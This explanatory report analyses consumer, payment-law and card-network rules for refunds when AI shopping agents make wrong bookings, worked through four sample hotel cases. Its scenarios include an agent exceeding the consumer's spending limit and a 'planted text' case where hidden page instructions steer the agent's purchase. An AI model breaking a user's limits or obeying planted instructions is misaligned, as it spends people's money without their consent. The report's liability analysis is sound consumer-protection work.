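The confirmation rules would help most in case 1. If the consumer had asked to confirm any booking above $300 and the agent booked the $360 room without asking, the provider would have broken Article 26. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that any breach of the new digital fairness duties would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. EU countries must already give consumers harmed by such practices access to remedies, including compensation. The consumer could therefore seek the cost of the mistake from the provider without showing that the hotel did anything wrong.

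If the consumer had allowed full autonomy, the provider could have booked the same room without breaking the confirmation rule. In case 2, a rule about price wouldn't stop the booking in Maine, but a consumer who confirmed every purchase might notice the wrong state.

The duties William Fry describes apply before the purchase and do not determine who pays if an agent follows the confirmation rules and still buys the wrong thing. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so payment law still governs the payment. Before the proposal appeared, Busch asked lawmakers to clarify whether contracts made through AI agents are valid. He warned that without clear liability rules, consumers have little reason to trust agents, and said the answer also depends on contract law, the AI Act and product liability rules.

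The proposal's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that consumers keep their rights when they use an agent, even a fully autonomous one. A consumer could therefore still return the wrong water filter. But according to Legal 500's article, the proposal rests on the premise that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for that consumer, which could also hurt consumers. A hotel could use it to argue that the booking was the consumer's own. William Fry compares this premise with a recent US appeals court ruling that, on the evidence so far, the user who directs Perplexity's shopping agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems.

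### Reactions to the proposal

Consumer groups and retailers disagree about the Digital Fairness Act as a whole, but have said little about AI agents. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, issued the day before publication, supports clear bans on manipulative design. The retail associations EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe object that the proposal would overburden shops and want better enforcement of existing law, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Neither statement mentions AI agents.

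The scholars quoted by the German Science Media Center in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) see the Act as an important update to consumer law if authorities enforce it consistently. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would adequately protect people who use AI agents.

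In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes the more specific criticism that the proposal leaves too much for users to do. Her main example is addictive features such as autoplay, which companies could leave on as long as they provided an off switch. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies turned a legal protection into an obstacle for users.

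She leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis, but her concern seems to apply to Article 26 too. People setting up an agent for the first time may choose full autonomy just to get started, before they know what mistakes it makes. Requiring confirmation by default would protect them better, though if they are asked often, they could start approving purchases without reading the requests.

### British payment rules and section 75

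After leaving the EU, the UK kept PSD2's main protections in its Payment Services Regulations 2017. The rules on consent, proof, next-day refunds and the 13-month limit work in much the same way, and the consumer normally bears at most £35 of a loss from a stolen card or login. A consumer who disagrees with the bank's decision can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and the ombudsman's decision binds the bank if the consumer accepts it.

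For credit cards, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 partly replaces these rules. Under section 83, cardholders aren't liable for another person's use of their credit unless that person acted, or the law treats them as having acted, as the cardholder's agent. If the AI agent's provider is the cardholder's agent in law, the issuer can argue that the cardholder has to pay for the booking. If the software is only a tool, the issuer can argue that no other person used the card.

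Section 75 of the same Act is more useful when the seller is at fault. It makes the credit card issuer jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract, so the consumer can claim from either. The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The consumer doesn't have to approach the seller first. The House of Lords confirmed in 2007 that the right also covers purchases abroad. Unlike the US rules, Section 75 doesn't restrict claims by distance from the consumer's home or cap them at the unpaid balance.

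In case 3, a British guest who booked a falsely listed room by credit card could therefore recover the price from the issuer. The claim can include further losses. If a hotel cancelled a $280 booking in breach of contract and the guest had to pay $420 for a similar room, the guest could claim the extra $140 on top of the refund.

As with the US right, section 75 doesn't help with cases 1 and 2 when the seller is an innocent hotel.

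The consumer might instead base a section 75 claim on their contract with the agent provider. If they paid more than £100 for the agent subscription by credit card and the provider broke the contract by ignoring the $300 limit, the card issuer could share liability for the resulting loss, even though the hotel did nothing wrong. The £100 threshold would exclude most cheap monthly subscriptions, and the consumer would still have to prove the breach.

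The right also depends on a link between the cardholder, the issuer and the seller. A token that charges the consumer's credit card directly should preserve that link. If the consumer instead loads money into an agent's wallet and the agent later spends it on a hotel room, the issuer can argue that the card financed only the top-up. A booking site that takes payment for a room supplied by someone else can cause a similar problem.

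Under the rules now in force, the four cases would probably turn out as follows:

| Booking | EU card | UK credit card |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits broken | Disputed | Disputed; section 75 may help if the provider broke its own contract |
| 2. Vague instruction misread | No refund from the issuer | No refund from the issuer |
| 3. False listing | Claim against the hotel, or a chargeback | Good claim under section 75 |
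| 4. Thief logs in | Refund, less €50 at most unless the consumer was grossly negligent | Refund, less £35 at most |
| 4. Planted text | Disputed | Disputed |

Section 75 doesn't cover debit cards or bank transfers. Since October 2024, however, British banks have had to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. If a fraudster instead uses planted text to trick the customer's AI agent, the bank could argue that this scheme doesn't apply because nobody deceived the customer, even though the customer loses the money in the same way.

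### The Treasury's consultation and the regulators

HM Treasury opened its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* in July 2026. Pinsent Masons report that the Treasury accepts that current rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI". According to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom consultation on modernisation of payments regulation* (2026), the Treasury is asking whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments are still appropriate when an AI agent starts or manages a payment.

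The consultation closed on 6 October and has not changed the law. The government plans to move technical rules from legislation to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and payment firms, while keeping core consumer protections in statute, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments*. Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services* adds that these technical rules include those on strong customer authentication. Without waiting for Parliament, the FCA could then make it easier for agents to pay. If refund rights count as core protections, changing who bears the loss would still take legislation, so the two changes could come at different times.

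Two other parts of the consultation could affect agents. The Treasury wants to support variable recurring payments, which let a consumer approve a series of bank payments within set limits. If an agent used them with a limit of $300 per payment, the bank could refuse the payment for the $360 booking. The Treasury also plans to bring certain stablecoins issued in the UK under payment regulation. Consumers might gain some protection for payments in those coins, but the plan would not cover a dollar stablecoin issued in the US.

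In March 2026, the FCA named agentic payments as a policy question in a formal priorities report for the first time, but did not change any rules, according to Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026). NatWest and Lloyds were already running pilots. In July, the FCA's Mills Review assumed that AI agents would be widely used in 2030, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026). GoCardless, a payments company that is building services for agents, also notes that the Treasury made agentic payments one of five priorities in its plan for AI in finance.

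The FCA's Consumer Duty requires banks and other authorised firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A bank that offers its own shopping agent would have to consider this duty, but an agent provider with no financial licence generally wouldn't.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, can act against a much wider range of companies. Since April 2025, it has been able to decide for itself that a business broke consumer law, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate consumers. These powers have no exception for AI. If an agent provider misled British consumers about how reliably its agent follows spending limits, the CMA could order it to compensate them all, without each of them having to sue.

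## Card chargebacks: how a disputed agent purchase is decided

A guest with no right to a refund under payment law may still get one through a chargeback. Card networks run chargebacks under their own rules, which cover debit as well as credit cards and apply in most countries. For example, a US guest who paid by debit card for a falsely advertised room has no claim under Regulation E but can ask the card issuer for a chargeback.

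The cardholder isn't a party to the chargeback rules. Visa's rule book governs the financial institutions in its network, and Visa tells cardholders with payment questions to contact their issuer. A cardholder can ask for a chargeback but usually can't force the issuer to pursue one, whereas a court can enforce a statutory right.

### From the complaint to the final loss

The process starts when the cardholder tells the issuer what went wrong, usually within 120 days of the payment. For a later service, such as a hotel stay, the 120 days generally run from the date of the service, with a limit of 540 days after the payment. A guest who pays in January for a stay in August and tries to cancel in June is probably still in time, even though the US deadline for billing errors has passed. Mastercard's limits vary with the reason for the dispute, the region and the stage, according to Chargeflow's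 *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*, so the guest should ask the issuer which date applies.

The issuer decides whether to pursue the complaint and gives it a reason code that identifies the cardholder's claim. The merchant may then get a chance to settle. Mastercard first asks the merchant to respond with a refund, a voucher or evidence, and the formal chargeback follows if the merchant doesn't reply, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026). Visa's Order Insight tool shows details of the order to clear up confusion about a legitimate charge.

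If the dispute goes ahead, the issuer temporarily credits the cardholder and pulls the money back from the merchant, as CardPaymentOptions' *How to Fight Chargebacks* describes. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence through its acquirer. A timeline from the acquirer Elavon gives these limits for Mastercard payments:

- The acquirer has 45 days from receiving the dispute to send a rebuttal.
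- The issuer then has 45 days to open pre-arbitration, a last attempt to settle.
- The acquirer has 30 days to respond.
- The issuer has 10 days to escalate the case to arbitration, where Mastercard decides it.

A case that uses all this time reaches arbitration after 130 days. Visa's stages are generally shorter. Merchants have less time than these limits allow, because their processor sets an earlier deadline for submitting evidence.

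If the merchant loses the dispute, the acquirer takes the purchase price and a fee from the merchant, and bears the loss itself only when the merchant can't pay. The agent provider is not part of this process. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback services to merchants, finds no network rule that makes the provider liable for a chargeback. Large merchants can shift the loss to the provider by contract, but smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power, according to Goodwin.

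If the merchant wins, the issuer can normally take the temporary credit back from the cardholder. But a chargeback only divides the loss between the banks and the merchant. The issuer's legal duty to its customer is separate, so an issuer that loses a chargeback may still have to refund an unauthorised payment.

### How the cardholder's words decide the code

A cardholder who tells the issuer that they did not authorise an online purchase is alleging fraud, usually under code 10.4 at Visa or 4837 at Mastercard. A complaint that the purchase was not as described leads to a consumer dispute, under Visa's 13.3 or Mastercard's 4853. The Mastercard code also covers services that the merchant never provided, and Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) has a separate heading under that code for some travel disputes.

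Card networks have no dispute code for a bad choice by a consumer's agent. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* finds no agent-specific code in either network's public dispute guide, and no place in the dispute file for the consumer's instruction or how the agent interpreted it. Mastercard's May 2026 guide still had no such code, according to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*.

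The issuer therefore has to fit the complaint into a code written for human shoppers. Suppose a guest writes, "I told my agent to spend at most $300, and it spent $360." The issuer could treat this as fraud, because the guest never allowed a payment of $360, or as a complaint about the purchase, because the guest did let the agent buy a room. Visa's *Security and Trust* says that Visa is giving agent purchases their own transaction identifiers so that banks can recognise them. An issuer that knows an agent paid still has to decide which code to use.

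A guest whose agent broke a limit has a better chance of winning under a fraud code, because the hotel then has to connect the cardholder with the order. Under a consumer-dispute code, the hotel only has to show that the room matched its description, which is easy if the agent ordered exactly what the hotel advertised.

Some cardholders will exploit this. Merchants call it "friendly fraud" when cardholders, out of confusion or to get free goods, dispute purchases they really made. Reshmi Suresh, head of agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, expects false claims that an agent "went rogue" (*Agentic commerce liability is still being written*). A guest with a genuine complaint should tell the issuer about the agent and the limit it broke. Denying all knowledge of the charge would be untrue, and the hotel or the agent provider may have records that show this. The denial may also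 lead the issuer to cancel the card.

### What the merchant can prove

In an ordinary fraud dispute, the merchant tries to show that the cardholder personally placed the order. Its evidence might include the device's identifying details, the IP address and a browsing history that shows someone comparing rooms before choosing one. When an agent places the order, this evidence is often missing or misleading. Chargeflow points out that the IP address belongs to the agent platform's server and that the agent may leave little or no browsing history.

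In 2023 Visa introduced a rule, Compelling Evidence 3.0, that made it easier for merchants to contest fraud disputes. A merchant can defeat a fraud claim by showing two earlier payments on the same card that the cardholder didn't dispute, if details such as the device or internet address match those of the disputed payment. This will seldom help a hotel that the agent has just found, because the guest has never paid there before. Even when there are earlier payments, the details may not match, because the guest may have paid from a phone and the agent from a data centre.

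A record of the guest's instruction could replace this evidence. Suresh warns that without a signed mandate, a dispute over what the shopper authorised is "a coin flip", and that issuers tend to side with the cardholder. A record can also defeat the cardholder's claim, for example by showing that the guest approved the $360 room in ChatGPT Wallet, which asks for approval again if a key detail changes.

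In a consumer dispute, the hotel needs its listing, the booking confirmation and its cancellation terms, which are the same whether the user or the agent made the booking. Goodwin advises merchants to show their refund terms to the user, not only to the agent, before the agent completes the purchase.

### Visa's rules for agent providers

Visa introduced a framework for agent purchases on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. In the edition of 24 October 2026, the rules are in section 4.1.23, "Agentic Platform Requirements". As Chargeflow describes them, the main ones are:

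- **Consent (4.1.23.3).** The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and check their identity before its agent stores a card or acts on an instruction. Each instruction must have an expiry date.
- **Limits (4.1.23.4).** The agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set. It must pay with the token issued for it and pass the cardholder's details to the merchant.
- **Confirmation (4.1.23.8).** An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the payment is processed.
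- **Repeat orders (4.1.23.9).** The cardholder must consent to repeat purchases, which continue until the cardholder changes or cancels them or they expire.
- **Responsibility (4.1.23.10).** The cardholder is responsible for any action the agent provider takes.

Providers can delete the confirmation 120 days after the network processes the payment, which is too soon for many travel bookings. If the network processes a payment on 10 January, the provider can delete the confirmation after 10 May. A guest who arrives in August could still be in time to start a dispute, but the provider may no longer have the document that shows what the agent ordered. The confirmation also doesn't record why the agent chose a particular room, so it may not help much in a dispute about a vague instruction.

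Visa's rule on responsibility treats the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted by TinyFish. Read literally, it makes the guest responsible for the $360 booking, even though the agent broke another Visa rule by exceeding the $300 limit. Visa can disqualify a provider from its program, but that doesn't refund the guest. This section of Visa's rules doesn't set a dispute procedure for agent purchases, and Chargeflow notes that Visa hasn't explained how much weight an issuer should give the responsibility rule in a particular case.

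The rule can't remove a cardholder's statutory rights, so if a payment is legally unauthorised, the issuer must still give the cardholder the protection the law requires. But the rule could influence cases where the law is unclear. Under US credit card law, a charge is authorised if the person who made it had apparent authority. According to TinyFish, Visa requires the cardholder to acknowledge responsibility, and an issuer could use that acknowledgement as evidence that the cardholder gave the agent authority. The cardholder could reply that they accepted responsibility for an agent that would keep to their limits, because Visa's rules require the agent to keep to them.

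The rule covers registered agent providers. If a consumer types a card number into an agent outside Visa's system, the issuer can't rely on the rule and must apply the ordinary dispute rules. Using an unregistered agent may give the consumer a slightly better argument in a chargeback. That is a poor reason to use one, because unregistered agents lack the limits and identity checks that could prevent the mistake, and sharing a card number can weaken the consumer's rights under US payment law.

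Goodwin expects that complying with Visa's rules will probably shield a provider from network fines, but the provider's customers can still claim that it broke its contract or exceeded its authority.

### Mastercard's rules

Mastercard has no public equivalent of Visa's rule on responsibility. The rule book Mastercard (2026) issued in June has sections on the cardholder's right to dispute a payment and on limiting liability for unauthorised use, but its chapters on issuers, merchants and digital wallets have no heading on AI agents. Mastercard bars merchants from making customers waive their right to dispute a payment, so a hotel can't remove that right by having an agent tick a box.

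Mastercard's Agent Pay program registers and verifies each agent, then issues it a token, according to Digital Transactions. The token fits into the card fields of an ordinary checkout form, so merchants don't have to change their websites. The token makes the payment traceable but doesn't show whether the agent followed its instruction.

Mastercard has no express rule like Visa's, so issuers and merchants have to infer the answer from rules on stored cards, authentication and disputes, according to FBT Gibbons. This may help a cardholder whose agent broke a limit, because they can argue that the payment was unauthorised without having to overcome a rule that makes them responsible for the agent. But it also makes the issuer's decision harder to predict.

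### When the issuer bears the fraud loss

Merchants normally bear the loss when someone uses a card fraudulently online. If the buyer completes a 3-D Secure check, the loss usually moves to the issuer, which had the chance to verify the cardholder's identity. This "liability shift" applies only to fraud disputes, so it doesn't protect a hotel whose listing was false.

Agents disrupt the liability shift because they often can't complete the check, which is meant to detect signs that a person is present. FBT Gibbons describes two workarounds. The first lets a merchant start the check itself while the cardholder is away, if it can link the payment to an earlier one the cardholder authenticated. Mastercard uses a code called a Trace ID to make this link. This workaround fails for a hotel the agent has just found, because there is no earlier payment to link to. The second is an exemption for corporate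 cards, which the industry designed for business purchasing, not for people shopping with AI.

Visa's newer system checks identity earlier, when the consumer uses a passkey to authenticate the instruction to the agent. The agent later pays with a token tied to that instruction. In July 2026, Visa reported that agents had made live purchases in Europe this way, and that the passkeys supported compliance with EU rules on strong customer authentication. More than 30 issuers took part, according to TinyFish.

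Suresh explains that if the agent authenticates properly and the network issues the token correctly, the existing rules for such payments generally apply and the issuer carries the fraud risk. Neither network has created a separate liability shift for agents. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, has set up a task force to study how they could support agents. Chargeflow cautions that an agent's signature alone doesn't change who bears the loss.

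Suppose a thief gets into a guest's account and makes the agent book a $280 room. If the agent typed the card number into the hotel's checkout page and nobody completed an identity check, the hotel probably loses the $280 and pays a chargeback fee. If the agent paid with a properly authenticated token, the issuer probably bears the loss. Either way, the guest should get a refund, minus any small amount the law lets the issuer charge.

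The shift can still affect how the issuer treats the guest's claim. An issuer that can pass the loss to the hotel has little to gain by refusing the refund. If it has to bear the loss, it has a stronger reason to ask whether the guest authorised the agent. On a Visa card, it can also cite the rule on cardholder responsibility.

### The four bookings

| Booking | Closest codes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
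| 1. Limits broken | Visa 10.4, Mastercard 4837 | Uncertain, and harder for the guest if a registered agent paid by Visa |
| 2. Vague instruction misread | None | The hotel should win |
| 3. False listing | Visa 13.3 or 13.7, Mastercard 4853 | The guest should win with proof of the listing |
| 4. Thief logs in | Visa 10.4, Mastercard 4837 | The guest should win |
| 4. Planted text | Visa 10.4, Mastercard 4837 | Disputed |

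In case 1, the non-refundable room for $360, the hotel can easily defeat a claim that the room wasn't as described. A dispute under a fraud code is riskier for the hotel, which may have no evidence linking the guest to the order. If nobody authenticated the payment, the hotel could lose the full $360. If a registered agent paid with a Visa token, the hotel can show where the order came from, and the rule on responsibility supports its case.

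In case 2, the room in Maine matches both the hotel's listing and the guest's instruction. Chargeflow advises merchants to prove these two points. If the guest cancels in time and the hotel doesn't return the money, the guest has a new and much stronger complaint. Visa has a separate code, 13.6, for refunds that a merchant owes but hasn't paid.

Chargebacks are most useful in case 3. The guest can claim that the room wasn't as advertised or, after cancelling, use Visa's code 13.7 for cancelled services, which can apply when the merchant didn't properly disclose its cancellation terms at the time of purchase. The guest needs a copy of the listing from the day of the booking, which may be hard to find if only the agent saw it and the hotel has since corrected the page. An agent provider that saves the page at the time of purchase could supply the copy.

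A fraud code fits when a thief uses the agent, because the guest authorised neither the booking nor the person who ordered it. A literal reading of Visa's rule would make the guest responsible here too, since the agent provider carried out the thief's order. That reading is hard to reconcile with Visa's zero-liability policy for unauthorised charges, which was already in its rule book two years before the rules on agents (Visa, 2024). It also couldn't override the statutory limits on what the guest can lose.

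A booking caused by planted text is harder to classify. The guest set up the agent and kept control of the account, so the issuer's records may show a normal login and a valid token. If the booking also stayed within the guest's limits, nothing in the payment data would point to fraud. The guest would need the agent provider's record of the page containing the hidden instruction.

### Dispute-rate limits

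Merchants have to worry about the number of disputes as well as the cost of each one. Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program, known as VAMP, uses this ratio:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled card-not-present payments

In the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, Visa treats a merchant as excessive if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and these equal at least 1.5% of its card-not-present payments, which are mainly online and phone purchases (Visa, 2025). The percentage limit was 2.2% until April 2026, according to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026).

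A purchase counts twice in the ratio if the issuer reports it as fraud and the cardholder also disputes it, as Justt's *Visa VAMP's Tighter Threshold Is Now Live* explains. A booking site with 100,000 online payments a month would therefore reach the limit with 750 such purchases, or 0.75% of its sales. A merchant over the limit is charged $8 for each dispute or fraud report, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com. The 750 purchases would produce 1,500 disputes and fraud reports, for a total of $12,000.

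Mastercard runs a similar program. According to Chargeflow, it applies to merchants whose chargebacks in a month number 100 to 299 and equal 1.5% to 2.99% of the previous month's payments.

A small hotel may never have enough disputes to reach these limits, but its acquirer can still put pressure on it. Visa charges acquirers fees when the ratio across their merchants reaches 0.5%, and higher fees from 0.7%. An acquirer close to those levels has reason to act against a merchant whose own ratio is well below 1.5%. Goodwin warns that processors and acquirers may penalise merchants with high chargeback rates or stop serving them.

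Both networks count disputes over agent purchases the same way as other disputes. Chargeflow uses invented figures to show the possible effect. If customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agents' orders, and agents place a fifth of all orders, the overall dispute rate is 1.68% (0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6%). Without published dispute rates for agents' orders, it isn't clear whether merchants will see rates close to this.

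This pressure can help a consumer whose case is weak. VAMP excludes disputes that the merchant resolves through certain tools before they become formal, according to Justt. A hotel close to the limit may therefore refund $280 for the room in Maine, even though it would probably win the chargeback. It may also accept fewer orders from agents. Suresh wants merchants to score each agent on its average order size, return rate and chargeback rate, which would let a hotel turn away only the agents whose customers complain most.

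## Refunds from shops, agent platforms and card issuers' guarantees

A consumer who notices an agent's mistake will usually ask the shop for help before disputing the payment. The shop can refund the consumer without anyone deciding who was at fault.

When the law gives no right to cancel, a refund depends on the shop's policy. A US retailer that accepts returns within 30 days will normally accept them whether a person or an agent placed the order. A hotel that sold a non-refundable room for $360 can refuse a refund, but it might change the dates or offer a credit, especially if it still has time to resell the room.

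Paying with a token instead of the real card number can make an order harder to find. According to Park's (2026) post on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, the agent warns users after a ChatGPT Wallet purchase that the digits on the receipt may differ from those on their card. A hotel that searches for the last four digits of the guest's real card may find nothing, so the guest should give the booking number.

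### Why the shop stays the seller

Companies that build agent checkouts generally leave the shop as merchant of record. SellerAI's *Instant Checkout* explains that OpenAI did this with Instant Checkout, which it announced in 2025. The feature uses the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard from OpenAI and Stripe through which ChatGPT sends the order to the shop's own system. The retailer also remains the seller under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a rival standard that Google announced in January 2026.

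This arrangement suits both sides. The shop already has the stock and an acquirer, and sets the price and cancellation terms. An agent provider that became the merchant of record would be responsible for refunds and chargebacks on products it had never handled. Shops also want to keep their customers. OpenAI tells businesses that they keep control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

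The arrangement works well for the consumer in case 3, because the hotel that published the false listing is also the company that owes the refund. In case 1, the guest has to ask for the $360 back from a hotel that did nothing wrong and may lose a night's income if it agrees. The agent provider made the mistake but received none of the $360, so the guest's complaint against it is about faulty service, not a refund of the price.

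If the agent provider were the merchant of record, a refund or a successful chargeback would take the money from the company that made the mistake. Some travel sites already sell rooms in their own name, so a site that also ran the booking agent could be easier to hold responsible than the provider of an independent agent that booked the same room.

OpenAI's *Commerce policies* require shops that sell through ChatGPT's commerce features to list products truthfully, deal with customers' concerns and avoid misleading refund terms. The policies also restrict some travel services with a high risk of chargebacks, such as charter flights and cruise tickets. OpenAI could act against a hotel that broke these rules, but the guest would still need a refund from the hotel. A hotel that simply has a website an agent can visit may never have agreed to the policies.

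### ChatGPT Wallet

With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent fills in the shop's ordinary payment page, so the shop doesn't have to adopt a protocol. Park explains that the shop handles cancellations and refunds, while the card issuer handles disputes. The Wallet accepts US credit cards but not debit cards. This helps users in case 3, where US law protects credit cardholders better than debit cardholders.

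OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on the day of the launch, make users mostly responsible for what their agents buy. Section 14 covers dots, the OpenAI agents that use the Wallet. It reads: "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." Users must set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. The section does not promise refunds from OpenAI or include a procedure for complaining to the company about a wrong purchase.

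A guest in case 1 could therefore be passed from one company to another without getting a refund. The hotel can blame the agent, and OpenAI can cite its terms and tell the guest to contact the card issuer. The issuer then has to fit the complaint into dispute rules that have no category for an agent's mistake. The terms don't necessarily settle what OpenAI owes for the mistake, but the guest may have to bring a legal claim to find out.

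The Wallet's separate terms are more helpful to users. According to Park, an approval covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen. If the guest approves a room for $300 and the hotel charges $360, the record of the approval shows that the guest didn't agree to the extra $60.

The screen also shows any recurring charge, but Park doesn't list cancellation terms among the details it displays. Unless the room description includes them, a guest could approve a $290 room without realising it is non-refundable.

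An approval screen can resolve other misunderstandings. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for a gift costing about $100. The agent proposes a set of herbs for $59.97 before tax, and the approval screen shows the full $66.30. A guest whose $285 room costs $325 after tax would likewise see the full price before paying, even if the agent had misunderstood the limit.

The screen also makes case 4 less likely. A thief who got into the guest's ChatGPT account would still have to pass the face or fingerprint check. If planted text made the agent choose an unwanted room, the guest could notice it. OpenAI's plan to let users approve purchases in advance would remove this last check for purchases within the limits.

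### Google, Amazon, PayPal and Stripe

Google's buying agent pays on the retailer's site after the user confirms the purchase. The retailer is still the seller, so the user takes a complaint to the retailer first and then to the card issuer.

Amazon has two kinds of agent purchase, with different routes to a refund. When its price-watching tool buys something from Amazon's own stock, Amazon runs both the agent and the shop, so it has a record of the price the customer set and can refund the order itself. Buy for Me, which Amazon began testing in 2025, buys from other brands' websites, and the brand handles returns. Both purchases start in the Amazon app, so a customer could easily complain to the wrong company.

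Buyers who pay with PayPal can have a dispute decided by someone other than the shop. Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025) reported that PayPal's wallet in ChatGPT would include its buyer and seller protections. Alex Chriss, PayPal's chief executive at the time, said that these included package tracking and dispute resolution, according to City AM's *PayPal teams up with OpenAI to enable payments in ChatGPT*. A PayPal shopping guide also describes paying inside Perplexity's chat.

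Under PayPal's ordinary buyer protection, the customer opens a dispute with the seller through PayPal. If they can't agree, the customer can ask PayPal to decide. The protection covers purchases that don't arrive or that differ significantly from the seller's description. It is therefore much more likely to help when an agent books a room from a false listing than when the room matches its listing but not the customer's instructions.

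Stripe takes little responsibility for purchases made with its consumer wallet. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* make the buyer responsible for the purchases and the shop responsible for quality, accuracy, returns and refunds. The only stated exception on refunds is for purchases under separate "Sold Through Onelink" terms.

The table compares the usual routes for a complaint about a completed purchase.

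| Service | Who takes the complaint | Who decides | Who pays a refund | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Shop, then card issuer | Shop, or the issuer and card network | Usually the shop | The approved merchant, items and total |
| Google's buying agent | Retailer, then card issuer | Retailer, or the issuer and card network | Usually the retailer | The user's confirmation and the order |
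| Amazon, from its own stock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | The customer's target price and the order |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | The other brand, then card issuer | The brand, or the issuer and card network | Usually the brand | The order |
| PayPal | Seller, through PayPal | PayPal, if the two can't agree | Usually the seller | The payment and each side's evidence |
| Stripe's wallet | Shop, then card issuer | Shop, or the issuer and card network | Usually the shop | The order and payment |

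A shop doesn't normally receive the consumer's original instruction through any of these routes, so consumers should save the conversation in which they gave it, along with the confirmation. The first version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol lets shops send ChatGPT updates about an order, including refunds, but doesn't give ChatGPT a say in whether the shop pays one.

### American Express's guarantee

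American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, promising to pay for some mistakes that agents make, and called it an industry first. The company issues cards, runs the network and acts as acquirer, so it can often see both sides of a purchase and decide a claim without involving another bank.

American Express's guarantee doesn't appear to be in operation yet. In its April release, the company said it would offer the protection "in the future", and it was still developing its system for registering agents. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* outlines the terms and says that the full conditions will follow. Pogorelec reports that ChatGPT Wallet became the first product to connect to American Express's agent system in November. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) refers to "existing" card protections, so the new guarantee may not cover Wallet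 users.

According to the outline, the guarantee will cover US credit cards that American Express itself issues. The agent must be registered with the company and connected to its developer kit. These requirements exclude an agent that types an ordinary card number into a checkout page, and probably most agents that people run at home.

American Express must also receive the customer's "authenticated purchase intent" from the agent. This is a record of what the customer wanted to buy, with a check that the customer approved it. A consumer's claim could fail if the agent provider never sent the record.

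The errors covered include purchases that deviate from this intent. The customer doesn't have to show why the agent went wrong or that the shop did anything improper. The word "include" means other errors could also be covered, but the outline gives no examples.

Before claiming, the customer must start a return with the shop where possible. For a water filter, that means sending it back or at least asking to. For a non-refundable hotel room, a request to cancel would presumably be enough, though the outline doesn't define "where possible" for travel. A successful return leaves American Express with less to pay, so the shop may still bear part of the cost.

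American Express's guarantee covers the full price and "other reasonable charges" that the customer incurs directly because of the error. Return postage and a hotel's cancellation fee should qualify. It is less clear whether a guest could claim the extra cost of a replacement room. If the agent booked a $280 room on the wrong date and the guest had to pay $420 for another, American Express might accept that the error directly caused the $140 difference, or argue that the difference arose because the guest chose a more expensive room.

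Customers may not be able to claim when their request is subjective or impossible to verify. American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A request for "the best refundable hotel under $300" combines a subjective term with two conditions that can be checked, refundability and price. A fair reading would still cover a claim that the agent booked a $360 room, but not a complaint that a better hotel was available. The outline doesn't explain how the company will treat such requests.

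American Express decides the claims and can change the terms at any time. Customers can still use their ordinary dispute rights if it rejects their claims. The outline doesn't state whether American Express will try to recover the money from the agent provider. If it doesn't, the provider has less financial reason to prevent mistakes, although American Express could refuse to register agents that cause too many.

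### The guarantee in the four bookings

Case 1 is the clearest fit, if the record contains the $300 limit and the requirement that the room be refundable. The guest would ask the hotel to cancel and, if it refused, claim the whole $360. By comparison, the guest's claim under US payment law is weak, and a chargeback might not succeed.

The result could change if the agent showed the guest the $360 room before paying, because the approved intent might then be the $360 booking itself, which the purchase would match. The guarantee is therefore more useful for agents that buy on their own under earlier instructions than for those that ask for approval each time, as ChatGPT Wallet does now.

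In case 2, the guest's claim depends on what the agent recorded. If it recorded only "Portland", the room in Maine doesn't deviate from the recorded intent. If it recorded "Portland, Oregon" and then booked Maine, the guest should have a good claim. An agent that shows the guest the city and state when it records the request could prevent the mistake, or prove it if it still happens.

American Express's promise covers errors by AI agents, but the false listing in case 3 is the hotel's fault. American Express could therefore reject the claim, even though the guest didn't want a non-refundable room. The guest would do better with an ordinary card dispute.

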